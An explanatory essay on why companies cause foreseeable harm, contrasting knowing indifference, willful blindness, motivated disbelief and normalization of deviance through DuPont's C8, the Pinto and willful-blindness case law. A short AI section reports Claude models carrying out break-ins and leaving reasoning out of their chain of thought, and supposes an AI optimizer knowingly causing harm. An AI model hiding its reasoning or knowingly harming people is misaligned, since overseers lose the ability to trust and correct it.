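# Willful blindness, motivated disbelief and normalization of deviance in corporate harm

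## Four states of mind behind a foreseeable harm

Companies sometimes injure customers, workers or the public in ways that somebody could have predicted. Lawyers, economists, psychologists and sociologists have tried to explain why, and they disagree mostly over what the people in charge knew. One tradition, strong in economics and law enforcement, assumes that managers saw the danger and went ahead because it was profitable. Criminal courts have also long dealt with people who took care not to find out. Psychologists have studied how having a stake in the answer changes what people are willing to believe. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan 1998) describes how engineers and managers at NASA got used to damage in the space shuttle's rocket boosters in the years before the loss of the Challenger in 1986.

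These explanations are easy to confuse because in each case outsiders see a company that kept selling a dangerous product. A hypothetical company helps to distinguish them.

### One heater, told four ways

Suppose a company is about to sell 200,000 gas heaters. Each has a valve that should shut off the gas when the flame goes out. In roughly one heater in 10,000, the valve will stick open and the leaking gas will cause a fire, for a total of about 20 fires. A better valve costs $4 more, or $800,000 for the whole run. Each fire does $150,000 of damage, $3 million in total, but most owners will be unable to show that the valve was at fault, so the company expects to pay for only three fires, or $450,000.

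On these figures the better valve is a bargain for everyone taken together and a waste of money for the company. What drives the two apart is an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Here it comes to $2.55 million, and it lands on the owners and on whoever lives upstairs. (Economists often keep the word for people outside the sale, such as the upstairs neighbor. The wider sense suits this case better, since owners who know nothing about the valve have no chance to bargain over it.)

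The fires are also a foreseeable harm, meaning damage that someone with the information available at the time could have predicted. That information has to include what the company could easily have found out as well as what it had on file. Otherwise managers could make any harm unforeseeable by keeping no records.

Now suppose the managers have all these numbers, compare $800,000 with $450,000, and ship the heater with the cheap valve. This is knowing indifference, which means believing that an act will probably harm others and doing it anyway because the harm carries no weight in the decision. The managers count the fires only as legal bills. Scholars use the term "amoral calculator" for a firm that breaks rules or does harm whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Vaughan described this as the most widely accepted model of corporate crime.

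People can foresee a harm without being indifferent to it. Every carmaker can predict that some of its cars will kill someone, but few people conclude that selling cars shows contempt for life. The heater managers would be in a similar position if they had counted the full cost of all 20 fires, had no better valve to buy, and had found that unheated homes would do more damage than the fires.

Suppose nobody at the company knows the valve's failure rate. The head of the heater division has seen two valves come back from a pilot sale stuck open, and she is fairly sure what an endurance test would find. She cancels the one booked for March and tells the technicians to scrap returned valves without opening them. This is willful blindness, which means strongly suspecting a fact and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Many courts treat it as knowledge, and the Supreme Court of the United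 States, in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), made the strong belief and the deliberate steps its two requirements. The cancelled test would prove little without the suspicion. If an accountant had cut every laboratory booking to save money, and nobody had worried about the valve, the same test result would be missing from the company's files, but the explanation would be ordinary carelessness.

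Suppose instead that nobody cancels anything. The heater goes on sale, and after the first winter there are eleven reports of fires. The managers read all of them. One owner had pushed a sofa against the vent, another had bought the heater secondhand, and a third had skipped the yearly service. The managers conclude that people are misusing the product, and they rewrite the manual. Each explanation is plausible. But when a report points to the valve, the managers ask whether anything else could have started the fire, and something always could have. When a batch of heaters passes inspection, they don't ask whether the inspection would have caught a sticking valve. This is motivated disbelief, which means holding evidence of harm to a stricter standard than evidence of safety and so, sincerely or half-sincerely, not believing in the harm.

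The half-sincere version is probably common. A manager might argue forcefully that users were at fault and still not put the heater in his own child's bedroom, and it is hard to say whether he believes his own argument. By contrast, managers who applied the same standard to both kinds of evidence and still blamed the owners would simply be mistaken. A fair test would be to give them the same eleven reports about a competitor's heater and see what they concluded.

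In the last version of the story, the problem develops over six years. The specification requires the valve to close within 2 seconds. The first year's valves take 2.3 seconds, and the engineers calculate that the extra gas is harmless and sign a waiver. The next year's valves take 2.6 seconds, and the engineers compare that with the 2.3 that caused no trouble all winter. By the sixth year they are accepting valves that take 3.8 seconds, a few of which don't close at all. All the waivers are on file, nobody has hidden anything, and no one decided at any meeting to sell a dangerous heater. This is normalization of deviance, Vaughan's term for the process by which a group comes to treat repeated warning signs as acceptable. According to Vaughan, it happened at NASA among people who were following the rules.

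The waiver engineers and the user-error managers can look alike because both continue despite warnings. But the managers interpret the evidence to fit the answer they want, while the engineers may weigh each year's evidence fairly against a baseline that has shifted. A new engineer who joined in year five would inherit that baseline without any motive to favor a particular conclusion.

### Recklessness, negligence and plain ignorance

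Some of criminal law's terms for a person's state of mind are close to these four states. The standard American definitions are in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a template for legislatures. Under the code, people act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they should be aware of such a risk but aren't. In both cases, the lapse must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved.

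The division head would be reckless, not willfully blind, if she had the same suspicion about the valve but left the March test on the calendar and shipped in February without waiting for it. She would know about the risk but would have done nothing to avoid learning more. The Supreme Court placed willful blindness above recklessness and close to actual knowledge because of the added effort to stay ignorant. The company would be negligent if nobody had thought to test the valve, although any competent heater maker would have. It would be a case of plain ignorance if the supplier had quietly changed an alloy and no test then in use could have shown that the new one sticks. Nobody could have predicted those fires, so they would fall outside foreseeable harm.

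Under the *Model Penal Code*, knowledge of a result means awareness that it is "practically certain." If a company sells 200,000 heaters and each has a one in 10,000 chance of catching fire, the risk to any one buyer suggests recklessness at most. But the chance that none of the heaters catches fire is about two in a billion, so managers who know the failure rate are practically certain that somebody's home will burn down, though they can't say whose. The same decision looks like recklessness toward each buyer and like knowledge toward the buyers as a group.

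Under another clause of the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist." The division head who cancelled the test can't use that exception because she doesn't believe the valve is sound, but the user-error managers can if they are sincere. They would then have a defense to any offense that requires knowledge. They might have none where negligence is enough, since the Code excuses a mistake only if it rules out the state of mind that the offense requires.

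These states of mind are harder to tell apart in court than in the Code. Kenneth Simons complains in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* that judges offer little guidance about how much suspicion a defendant must have, and often leave open whether failing to ask is enough. If it is, much of what the Code would class as recklessness or even negligence could count as willful blindness. *The Language of Mens Rea*, an article on how sensitive jurors are to the wording of these definitions, also cites earlier experiments by the same researchers in which subjects had "profound difficulty" with some of the legal mental states, above all recklessness. So a jury's finding that executives were reckless is weaker evidence of their state of mind than the precise legal term suggests.

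### What turns on the difference

The teaching notes in Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* rank the Code's states of mind from most to least culpable, and most people would probably blame the managers who did the calculation more than the engineers who signed the waivers. The engineers are harder to judge because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed "in the actor's situation." It isn't clear whether that person is any competent heater engineer, who would have noticed the risk, or one who had seen six years of waivers and might not have.

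How much blame people deserve is also a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Managers who know that a heater starts fires have reasons to be cautious, if only to limit legal bills, but managers who are convinced it's safe have no reason to hold back and may double production.

Prevention also depends on the cause. The calculating managers respond to price. If the company has to pay for six fires instead of three, the bill comes to $900,000, which is more than the better valve costs, so they buy the valve. A heavy fine for knowingly selling a dangerous heater would give the division head one more reason to cancel the test. Fines have even less effect on the waiver engineers, who don't expect any fires. Vaughan argues more generally that people who see their conduct as normal expect benefits from it and no drawbacks, so they don't consider the threat of a sanction. She thinks people responsible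 for social harm deserve punishment, but she warns that if whoever signed is fired or jailed and the pressures and routines stay the same, the next person in the job may make the same decision.

The four states of mind also lead to different responses to new evidence and to questions. Suppose each decision-maker received a conclusive test report that nobody had asked for. The calculating managers already had the number and would carry on. The division head could no longer claim ignorance, so she would have to fix the valve or knowingly leave it unfixed, as the calculating managers do. The user-error managers would look for a flaw in the report. The waiver engineers would probably file it with last year's figures, unless somebody showed them the original 2-second specification alongside it. If a journalist instead asked whether the heater is safe, the calculating managers would have to lie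 to say yes. The division head could truthfully say that she has seen no test showing a problem. The other two groups would say yes and believe it, which would make them more convincing but no more reliable.

### Several at once

One company could contain all four states of mind. A laboratory technician knows that a valve sticks. His supervisor suspects it but prefers not to have it in writing. The product manager believes that users are at fault, partly because the supervisor never sent him evidence to the contrary, and the board reads in a one-page summary that the valve is "within accepted limits." Whether the company knew depends on whose knowledge counts. A group can also pass from one state to another. It may drift for years without suspecting anything, begin to suspect after the first death, avoid looking for a while, and finally weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it, with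 a lawyer present. An internal memo from that last stage would show that managers knew by then, but not that they knew in earlier years.

One person can be in more than one of these states at once. Vaughan cites Gilbert Geis's 1967 study of price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment, whose executives knew that their conduct was illegal. Geis found that they were following the norms of their industry and did not regard their conduct as deviant, although scholars had usually read the case as plain calculation because the executives planned and colluded. Knowledge and normalization were both present, so asking only whether the executives knew would miss part of the explanation.

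### The same question about AI

People who write about the risks of advanced AI often compare it with a company, and following the comparison takes a few technical terms. An optimizer is a system that selects actions by how well they serve an objective. Reinforcement learning is training that makes rewarded behavior more likely, and AI developers use it on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Chain of thought is the reasoning such a model writes before it acts or answers. It is the nearest thing AI has to an internal memo, though an incomplete one. Anthropic's (2026) review of four break-ins by its Claude models cautions that they don't always put everything into it. Writers draw opposite lessons from the comparison with companies. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) applies the usual argument for AI catastrophe to corporations to show that it proves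 too much, since powerful companies already pursue goals that don't match human ones and people mostly keep the trouble under control. Others cite companies as proof that well-informed actors will knowingly harm people when their objective rewards it. This assumes that the people in those companies knew about the harm. If they mostly did, a capable AI system with a bad objective has a clear precedent, and better information would not make it safer. If they mostly avoided the test, blamed the owners or signed one more waiver, the precedent is much weaker. It is then an open question whether an optimizer would have any reason to avoid knowing, or would foresee the fires and ship the product anyway.

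## The case that firms know and do not care

Vaughan credits the term "amoral calculator" to Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who in 1984 gave three explanations for why businesses break the law, drawing on interviews with American regulators and managers. Some firms break it because it is profitable. Others think of themselves as good citizens but disobey rules they find unreasonable. Others mean to comply but are too badly run to do so. Kagan and Scholz thought officials should punish the calculators, negotiate with the objectors and teach the incompetent, and that using any one approach on every firm would backfire. They also noticed that the types can overlap. A calculator that worries about its reputation may behave like a good citizen, and a manager who broke a rule purely for money may later persuade himself that the rule was silly.

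### What the calculation leaves out

The calculator follows a rule from the economics of crime and proceeds if the gain exceeds the chance of being caught times the penalty. Suppose a metal-plating works can save $2 million by dumping solvent into a river. Its managers put the chance of being caught at 10% and the penalty at $15 million. The expected penalty is $1.5 million, so dumping comes out $500,000 ahead. The neighbors will have to spend $5 million cleaning up their wells, but the managers would reach the same answer if the cleanup cost $50 million, because they don't count the neighbors' loss.

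The neighbors' loss affects the firm's calculation only indirectly, for example if worse damage is easier to detect or if courts set penalties by the size of the harm. Even then, the penalty has to make up for the times nobody is caught. If one offender in ten is caught, the court has to impose a $50 million penalty for $5 million of damage before the firm will treat the neighbors' loss as its own.

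Much of the model's appeal is that it assumes little about people. It doesn't require anyone to be cruel, only that managers' pay depends on earnings and that firms that turn down profitable harm lose ground to competitors that don't. Vaughan reports that scholars who favor the model also point out that business offenders plan, collude and reoffend in ways that look deliberate, and that executives have more to lose than most street criminals and so more reason to think about punishment.

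But the model makes two claims, and people often use evidence for one to support the other. The first is that firms behave as if somebody had weighed the harm against the profit. The second, which knowing indifference requires, is that somebody did so, knowing about the victims. Suppose a company promotes whoever runs the most profitable division, and the most profitable divisions are run by managers who sincerely doubt every warning. That company would respond to profit much as a calculating one would, although nobody in it had ever weighed deaths against profit.

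### Price-fixers and diesel engineers

Geis's study of the electrical-equipment price-fixers gave the model early support. Vaughan describes it as the first close look at what offending executives thought about their offenses. Some knew they were breaking the law and told Geis they had also been aware of the social harm.

Price-fixing is unusually easy for the people involved to recognize, though. The sellers' extra profit is the buyers' loss, so anyone who understands the scheme understands the injury, and people rarely attend secret meetings about prices without knowing their purpose. With a sticking valve or a toxic chemical, the profit doesn't come from the injury, the injury may never happen, and a manager can collect the profit without thinking about the injury.

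The Volkswagen diesel case is closer to the price-fixing case. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies in the United States and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. In the statement of facts attached to the plea, it admitted that supervisors had realized about ten years earlier that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would meet the new American limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. They had engineers write software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The emission controls worked properly during the test but much less well on the road, where, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Employees later deleted documents when they expected an investigation.

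Nobody could have written Volkswagen's software without knowing about the emissions limit, since its purpose was to distinguish a test from ordinary driving. It is about the strongest evidence there can be that people in a company knew they were breaking a rule. It is weaker evidence that they knew they were doing harm, and Volkswagen's guilt didn't depend on whether they did. Some of the engineers may have known that nitrogen oxides damage lungs and not cared. Others may have thought that the American limit was needlessly strict and that nobody would be worse off, which would put them closer to the objectors Kagan and Scholz described.

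### DuPont's choice in 1984

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out a company's calculation from its own files. It draws on thousands of documents disclosed in lawsuits against DuPont over PFOA, a chemical the company called C8 and used to make Teflon. From 1951 until 2013 DuPont released C8 from a plant in West Virginia into the air, the Ohio River and the ground.

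The files give a fairly clear timeline of what DuPont's staff knew. By the early 1960s the company's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s its scientists knew that the chemical doesn't break down and builds up in the blood. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, told DuPont that the fetuses of exposed rats had developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers. Two had eye and nostril defects, and the company moved women out of the C8 unit. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from nearby homes and public fountains and found C8 in it.

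That May the heads of nine business units met at headquarters with the chief toxicologist and other scientific and legal staff. They could stop using C8, keep using it and install equipment to cut emissions, or keep using it without the equipment. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted the company to stop using C8. They chose the third option, and DuPont went on to more than double production.

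Shapira and Zingales estimated the value of each choice in 1984 dollars. The memo of the meeting, which they posted online, contains two of the numbers they needed. Managers thought that replacing C8 would put $100 million to $200 million in annual profit at risk. An incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run.

| Item | Value in 1984 | Who bears or receives it |
|---|---|---|
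| Profits from continuing to use C8 | about $1.1 billion | DuPont |
| Building and running an incinerator | $18.8 million | DuPont |
| Illness and death near the plant | $369 million | residents |
| Legal payments up to 2017 | about $100 million | DuPont |

The health figure is deliberately low. It covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and six diseases that an independent science panel later linked to C8, and it excludes environmental damage. Even so, the harm is roughly twenty times the price of the incinerator. Someone who thinks Teflon was worth some pollution should still have wanted DuPont to buy the incinerator.

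For shareholders, the $19 million incinerator was worth building only if the chance of having to make $100 million in legal payments was above 19%. Delay made legal payments count for much less in this comparison. DuPont paid $670 million in 2017 to settle about 3,500 lawsuits, but at the 9.8% annual interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, that sum was worth only about $31 million in 1984.

Shapira and Zingales can't confirm what the executives believed, but they find it hard to imagine that the executives put their chance of being caught above 19%. They have better evidence from the industry as a whole. In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks late, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Companies had evidently been withholding a great deal without getting caught.

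They also list four strokes of bad luck for DuPont. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Robert Bilott, had made his career defending chemical companies and knew how to read their files. Managers and lawyers had written unguarded emails without realizing that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a hazardous substance to sue for the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. And Bilott's team spent settlement money on a health study of some 65,000 people. If each event had an even chance of happening, independent of the others, the chance of all four was about 6%.

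This last argument is probably weaker than it looks. The 6% is the probability of a large settlement by one particular route, but an executive in 1984 would have had to worry about every route, including a leak by an employee or a chance test by a state chemist. The total probability must be higher, though nobody knows by how much. Shapira and Zingales also leave damage to DuPont's reputation out of their break-even calculation. They think it mattered little because, by the time the news came out, the people involved in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. But if the executives had expected to lose another $90 million through reputational damage, the break-even probability would have fallen to 10%.

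The larger difficulty is showing that the executives believed C8 was harmful. Shapira and Zingales rule out the possibility that the executives were unaware of the potential risks, which seems right. But they concede that the files give no clear evidence that senior people consciously decided to harm anyone. The memo records a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure." Shapira and Zingales note that the memo omitted key details about the chemical, and they take this as a sign that damaging information had stayed in separate parts of the company. Some of the executives at the meeting may have thought the water was probably fine.

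An executive who thought C8 was harmless would have turned down the incinerator, but so would one who expected people to fall ill and thought DuPont would never pay. Shapira and Zingales have shown that polluting probably paid, which is enough for their argument about deterrence but doesn't show which of these beliefs DuPont's executives held. In 1991, DuPont scientists asked for money to study the effects of C8 exposure further, and executives refused, deciding to "do the study after we are sued." That sounds more like people who preferred not to find out than people who already knew.

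### What hiding something proves

Many writers argue that executives would not have hidden the evidence if they had really thought the product was safe. They can point to DuPont, which reported C8 to regulators under several different names. In 1994 it circulated numbered copies of a memo on the chemical's effects and required recipients to return them for shredding. One of its lawyers ran workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail, and complained in emails that the company would rather "save some money" than do the right thing.

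Concealment is evidence of knowledge, but companies also hide results they only fear will look bad. A firm that honestly believes its chemical is harmless still has reasons to keep an alarming rat study from journalists, competitors and juries, and a lawyer might advise it to. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that nine in ten companies that know of a harm would hide a bad test result, and that six in ten would hide it if they were only afraid of how it would look. Discovering a hidden result would then raise the odds that the company knew of a harm, rather than only feared bad publicity, by half, which is far from proof.

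The DuPont lawyer's emails date from around 2000, when litigation was under way, so they are weak evidence of what nine executives believed sixteen years earlier.

Some behavior is harder to explain by fear of bad publicity. People who take precautions for themselves or their staff but don't warn anyone else probably believe in the danger. On this view, the strongest evidence against DuPont is that it moved women out of the C8 unit without telling the town. DuPont may have thought only the workers were in danger, since they were probably exposed to far more C8 than people drinking the water. That explanation is harder to accept given what DuPont did later. It set its own limit of 1 part per billion for C8 in the community's water, found more than that around the plant, and replaced the limit with 150 parts per billion. The people responsible may have talked themselves into thinking the old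 limit was overcautious, but they must have noticed a problem.

### The Pinto memo

The best-known evidence for the amoral calculator is an internal Ford analysis of deaths from fuel fires. Ford introduced the Pinto, a cheap subcompact, in September 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could crush and puncture it. In 1977 *Mother Jones* published "Pinto Madness," an article by Mark Dowie, who had obtained the analysis. Ford's analysts had estimated that a safety improvement would cost $11 a vehicle on 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million, and would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. At $200,000 for a death, $67,000 for a burn and $700 for a vehicle, the benefit came to $49.5 million.

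Most readers concluded that Ford had put a price on its customers' lives, found it lower than the cost of the repair, and let them burn. In 1978 a California jury awarded $127.8 million to a badly burned boy, Richard Grimshaw, and the family of the woman who had been driving the Pinto. The judge cut the award heavily, and an appeal court upheld the reduced judgment in 1981. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three young women died in another Pinto. In 1980 the law professor Richard Epstein described the passions that built up before that trial and the steady publicity against the company. Ford got the trial moved to another town, and the jury acquitted it.

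The document doesn't fit the story. Ford's analysts wrote it in 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it can't have guided the original design. They wrote it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel systems. It dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered the cars and light trucks of every American manufacturer. The value it used for a life came from the regulator's own figures.

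The document is also a poor illustration of the calculator's rule, under which a firm considers only its own penalty and ignores the victims' loss. Ford's analysts left out the company's expected legal bills and counted the deaths at the government's price. One can object to that price, or to pricing a life at all, but the analysts were weighing costs and benefits to society. An amoral calculator would have had no use for such an analysis except to persuade a regulator.

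In a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case," the law professor Gary Schwartz went through these errors and argued that the Pinto was about as safe overall as competing subcompacts. Dowie had claimed at least 500 deaths from rear-impact fires in Pintos, but the regulator's data at the time of his article attributed 27 deaths to them. Corrections like these spread slowly. A columnist for the trade publication WardsAuto mentioned exploding Pintos in a piece about Toyota and retracted the remark only after a Ford manager referred him to Schwartz's article. Vaughan, writing seven years after Schwartz, still described the document as Ford's calculation for a decision about redesigning the car.

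None of this fully clears Ford. The California appeal court recounted evidence that Ford's own crash tests had shown the weakness of the tank and that fixes would have cost a few dollars a car, so somebody at Ford knew about the tests. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, went back to original documents, interviewed people about the case, and argue that there never was a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle. They see the Pinto as the routine product of separate units inside Ford, each doing its job within a wider network of organizations. They criticize the usual story for overemphasizing "decision-makers" in a single company and ignoring the industry and the legal setting.

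If Lee and Ermann are right, the Ford Pinto, the most famous case of knowing indifference, is mostly not an example of it. But the absence of a decision doesn't mean that nobody knew. An engineer could have watched a tank rupture in a test and passed the result along without anyone being asked whether to sell the car anyway. That engineer would have known about the danger, but it's much less clear that Ford weighed it. If its managers did weigh it, they misjudged the stakes. Kagan and Scholz noted that Ford's losses on sales of the 1978 Pinto, a model in which it had already corrected the defect, far exceeded the cost of recalling the older cars.

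### How often anyone has checked

Vaughan mainly objects that scholars have assumed the amoral calculator far more often than they have tested it. Many statistical studies have found that companies under economic strain break more rules. These studies compare whole companies, so they can't show how anyone inside reached a decision, but readers have tended to explain the result by assuming a calculating manager. The few studies with evidence of how executives thought relied on what they said afterwards, and most were designed to answer other questions. Vaughan attributes the lack of testing to the fact that outsiders rarely get to watch a company decide to break the law.

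Some researchers have studied punishment, since a firm that weighs costs and benefits should respond to it. Scholz (1997), writing thirteen years after his work with Kagan, reported that factories became safer after federal workplace inspectors penalized them, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. A defender of the model could reply that the fines may have been too small compared with the cost of safety for doubling one to matter, but then it's hard to see why a small fine had any effect at all. Perhaps the visit made managers look at something they had been neglecting, which would fit Kagan and Scholz's badly run firm better than their calculating one.

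Interviews and surveys give the model only modest support. Sally Simpson, a criminologist, concluded from interviews that managers mostly "do not think in deterrence terms." She and Raymond Paternoster later asked people how they would act in invented business situations and found some deterrent effect in some of the situations. Vaughan objects that researchers in such studies tell people that the conduct is illegal and what they stand to gain or lose, when it is in doubt whether managers know these things.

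The closest thing to a direct count comes from Peter Grabosky, who in 1989 analyzed 17 case studies of misconduct by public-sector organizations. Vaughan reports that he found evidence of careful weighing of costs and benefits in only 2 of them. Public agencies don't have shareholders, though, and a company with a profitable product may calculate more than a police department does. Evidence of weighing can also be missing from the record, particularly if a lawyer has been teaching people what not to write down. Most importantly, the count concerns calculation, and people can know that they are hurting somebody without calculating anything. For example, a manager may ship a product he knows is dangerous because the order is late, without weighing the costs and benefits.

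Vaughan grants that the calculator model may fit decisions to break the law in many circumstances, but she argues that too few people have looked closely enough to say which ones. Even the DuPont files, which are far more detailed than most, record the price of the incinerator but not what the nine executives expected to happen to the people drinking the water.

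## The case that firms arrange not to know

In 1991 DuPont's executives refused to pay for a further study of the chemical C8 until somebody sued. That is an odd decision for a company that simply weighs profits against penalties, because it could have used the results whether they cleared the chemical or showed how dangerous it was. The usual explanation is that legal penalties depend on what people knew, so a company can save money by not finding out. Courts have been trying to take away that saving for more than 150 years.

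### From a cask of copper to a suitcase

The doctrine of willful blindness began with a judge's remark in R v Sleep (1861). English prosecutors had charged a man who shipped a cask of copper, some of it stamped with the broad arrow that marks government property. The jury thought he'd had reasonable means of finding out about the stamps. The appeal judges quashed his conviction, and Justice Willes pointed out that the jury hadn't found that the man knew about the stamps or had willfully shut his eyes to them. Later judges took up the idea of willfully shutting one's eyes, and it was settled English law by the end of the century.

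The U.S. Supreme Court traced the American history of willful blindness in its *Global-Tech* opinion. In 1882 a federal trial judge in New Jersey told jurors that a man can't close his eyes whenever he pleases and then plead that he saw nothing. *Spurr v. United States* (1899) concerned a law against bank officers willfully certifying checks that the customer's account couldn't cover. The justices said an officer would break it if he purposely kept himself ignorant of whether the money was there. Some early defendants were companies. In 1911 an Arizona court applied the idea to a construction company accused of knowingly encouraging the importation of contract laborers, and in 1915 a federal court applied it to the Erie Railroad, accused of knowingly granting a concession to a shipper.

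The modern American doctrine of willful blindness dates from *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in a Mexican bar offered Charles Jewell marijuana, which he refused, and then $100 to drive a car into the United States, which he accepted. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. Jewell testified that he hadn't known it was there. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict him anyway if he was ignorant only because he had consciously avoided learning the truth, and the federal appeals court approved the instruction. Husak and Callender argue in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994) that courts wanted the concept so they could convict people of acting knowingly who may not have known.

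The *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but this clause misses some people who are willfully ignorant and catches some who aren't. Husak and Callender imagine a stranger who offers two tourists $100 each to carry a suitcase home, and assures them that one of the two suitcases is empty but won't say which. Neither tourist has reason to think it highly probable that his own suitcase holds contraband, yet both seem willfully ignorant. Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) describes the opposite error. A traveler thinks there is a 60% chance that his suitcase contains drugs, has no practical way to check, and makes no effort to stay ignorant. The clause could make him a knowing smuggler, although he has only taken a risk.

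Prosecutors soon used the *Jewell* instruction routinely in drug cases, and then extended it to white-collar cases. In *Patently Unusual*, the defense lawyer O'Toole (2011) argued that this extension was dangerous. A drug courier has an obvious reason not to look in the trunk, but a manager who didn't know about a false report from his division may simply have been managing badly. Some appeals courts guarded against this by requiring proof that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense later. Others, including the court that had decided *Jewell*, refused to require that proof.

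### A patent search that couldn't succeed

The Supreme Court first defined willful blindness in 2011, in a patent case about deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stays cool. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, so it carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design. Sunbeam undercut SEB's prices, and SEB sued Sunbeam. After Pentalpha learned of the lawsuit, it sold the fryers to two other American retailers.

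Pentalpha was liable for inducing the retailers' infringement only if it knew that their sales infringed a patent, and SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha had heard of the patent before the lawsuit. The lower court thought it was enough that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk. The justices found that test too loose, because a person can know of a risk without thinking it highly probable, and can disregard it without trying to avoid the truth. They required both a belief that infringement was highly probable and a deliberate effort to avoid confirming it, and held by eight votes to one that the evidence against Pentalpha was strong enough to meet that standard.

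Justice Samuel Alito's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relies heavily on the conduct of Pentalpha's president, John Sham. Sham was a named inventor on many American patents and knew that goods made for overseas markets don't usually carry American markings. When a lawyer asked him at trial whether the patent search would have gone better if the searcher had known about SEB's fryer, Sham replied only that patent searches aren't easy. The justices could think of no reason not to tell the searcher about the fryer except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability."

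Pentalpha paid for an inquiry that was unlikely to find the answer, and it got a letter that it could show to a court. A company that orders a safety study too small or too short to detect the suspected harm would be doing much the same thing.

Alito wrote that the appeals courts seemed to agree on the two requirements, though their wording differed. Simons (2022) objects that neither the *Model Penal Code* nor *United States v. Heredia*, a leading decision of the court that decided *Jewell*, requires deliberate avoidance. O'Toole also thought that few courts, if any, had required separate proof of it, and he expected prosecutors to use the doctrine less often because of the ruling.

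What counts as a deliberate action matters to companies. The head of the heater division clearly acted when she cancelled a test that was already scheduled. A manager more careful to avoid finding out would never have scheduled one. Sarch's definition would cover that manager too, because it requires only that a person with serious suspicions deliberately failed to take reasonable steps to learn more. Under the wording in *Global-Tech*, her lawyer could argue that she had done nothing. DuPont's refusal to fund a study falls between these two cases, because the executives made a decision, but only to leave things as they were.

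Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented in *Global-Tech*, as he had in *Jewell* 35 years earlier, when he sat on the appeals court. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and he argued that judges shouldn't stretch a statute by analogy. He also doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy. He asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying on the stand is as bad as one who knowingly puts a liar there. He objected that his colleagues seemed to be settling the matter for every federal crime that requires knowledge, in a patent case where they had not heard from criminal defense lawyers.

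Kennedy also thought the doctrine was unnecessary. Juries have to infer knowledge from conduct, and efforts to avoid confirming something can be good evidence that a person already believed it. On this view, Sham's silence might just show that he knew. English law allows a similar approach. *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a response to Sarch from an English lawyer, cites *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986) as the leading authority. In that case, a prosecution over an unlicensed sex shop, Lord Bridge said that a court may base a finding of knowledge on evidence that the defendant deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious.

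Kennedy's point makes it harder to say how often companies are really ignorant by choice, because a company that has arranged not to know will leave much the same records as one that knows and has arranged to look ignorant. Anyone who wants to know why companies cause harm needs to tell the two apart, though a judge may not.

### Whether chosen ignorance is as bad as knowledge

Courts usually defend the doctrine by saying that a person who chooses not to know is as much to blame as one who knows. Sarch makes this easy to accept with the example of a carmaker's chief executive who suspects that middle managers are doctoring emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters, never to mention the subject to him again and not to discuss it with any engineer who might know. His suspicion turns out to be right. Most people would probably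 not think much better of him than of a chief executive who knew about the doctoring.

The claim is harder to defend as a general rule. Anyone who suspects a harm and goes ahead is already reckless, whether or not he avoids finding out more. Defenders of the rule have to explain what the avoidance adds and why that is enough to make recklessness as bad as knowledge.

Husak and Callender think that some, but not all, willfully ignorant people are as blameworthy as those who know, depending partly on their motive for staying ignorant. Their main argument is that even equal blame would not justify convicting someone under a law that requires knowledge. Legislators who make it a crime to possess drugs knowingly haven't made it a crime to do something else just as bad. A court that convicts because the conduct is equally bad is punishing by analogy, and Husak and Callender illustrate where this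 can lead with a Nazi provision that let courts punish conduct under whichever law fitted best. This is a strong objection to what judges have done, but it doesn't apply to legislators, who can include chosen ignorance in the statute. The American False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, defines acting knowingly to include deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth.

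David Luban, whose 1999 article on contrived ignorance Kennedy cites, asks what the person would have done if he had known. Someone who would have gone ahead anyway seems as bad as someone who knew and went ahead, while a person who would have stopped is weak or cowardly but has some regard for the people he hurt. The difference is hard to prove, because a defendant can always say that he would have stopped.

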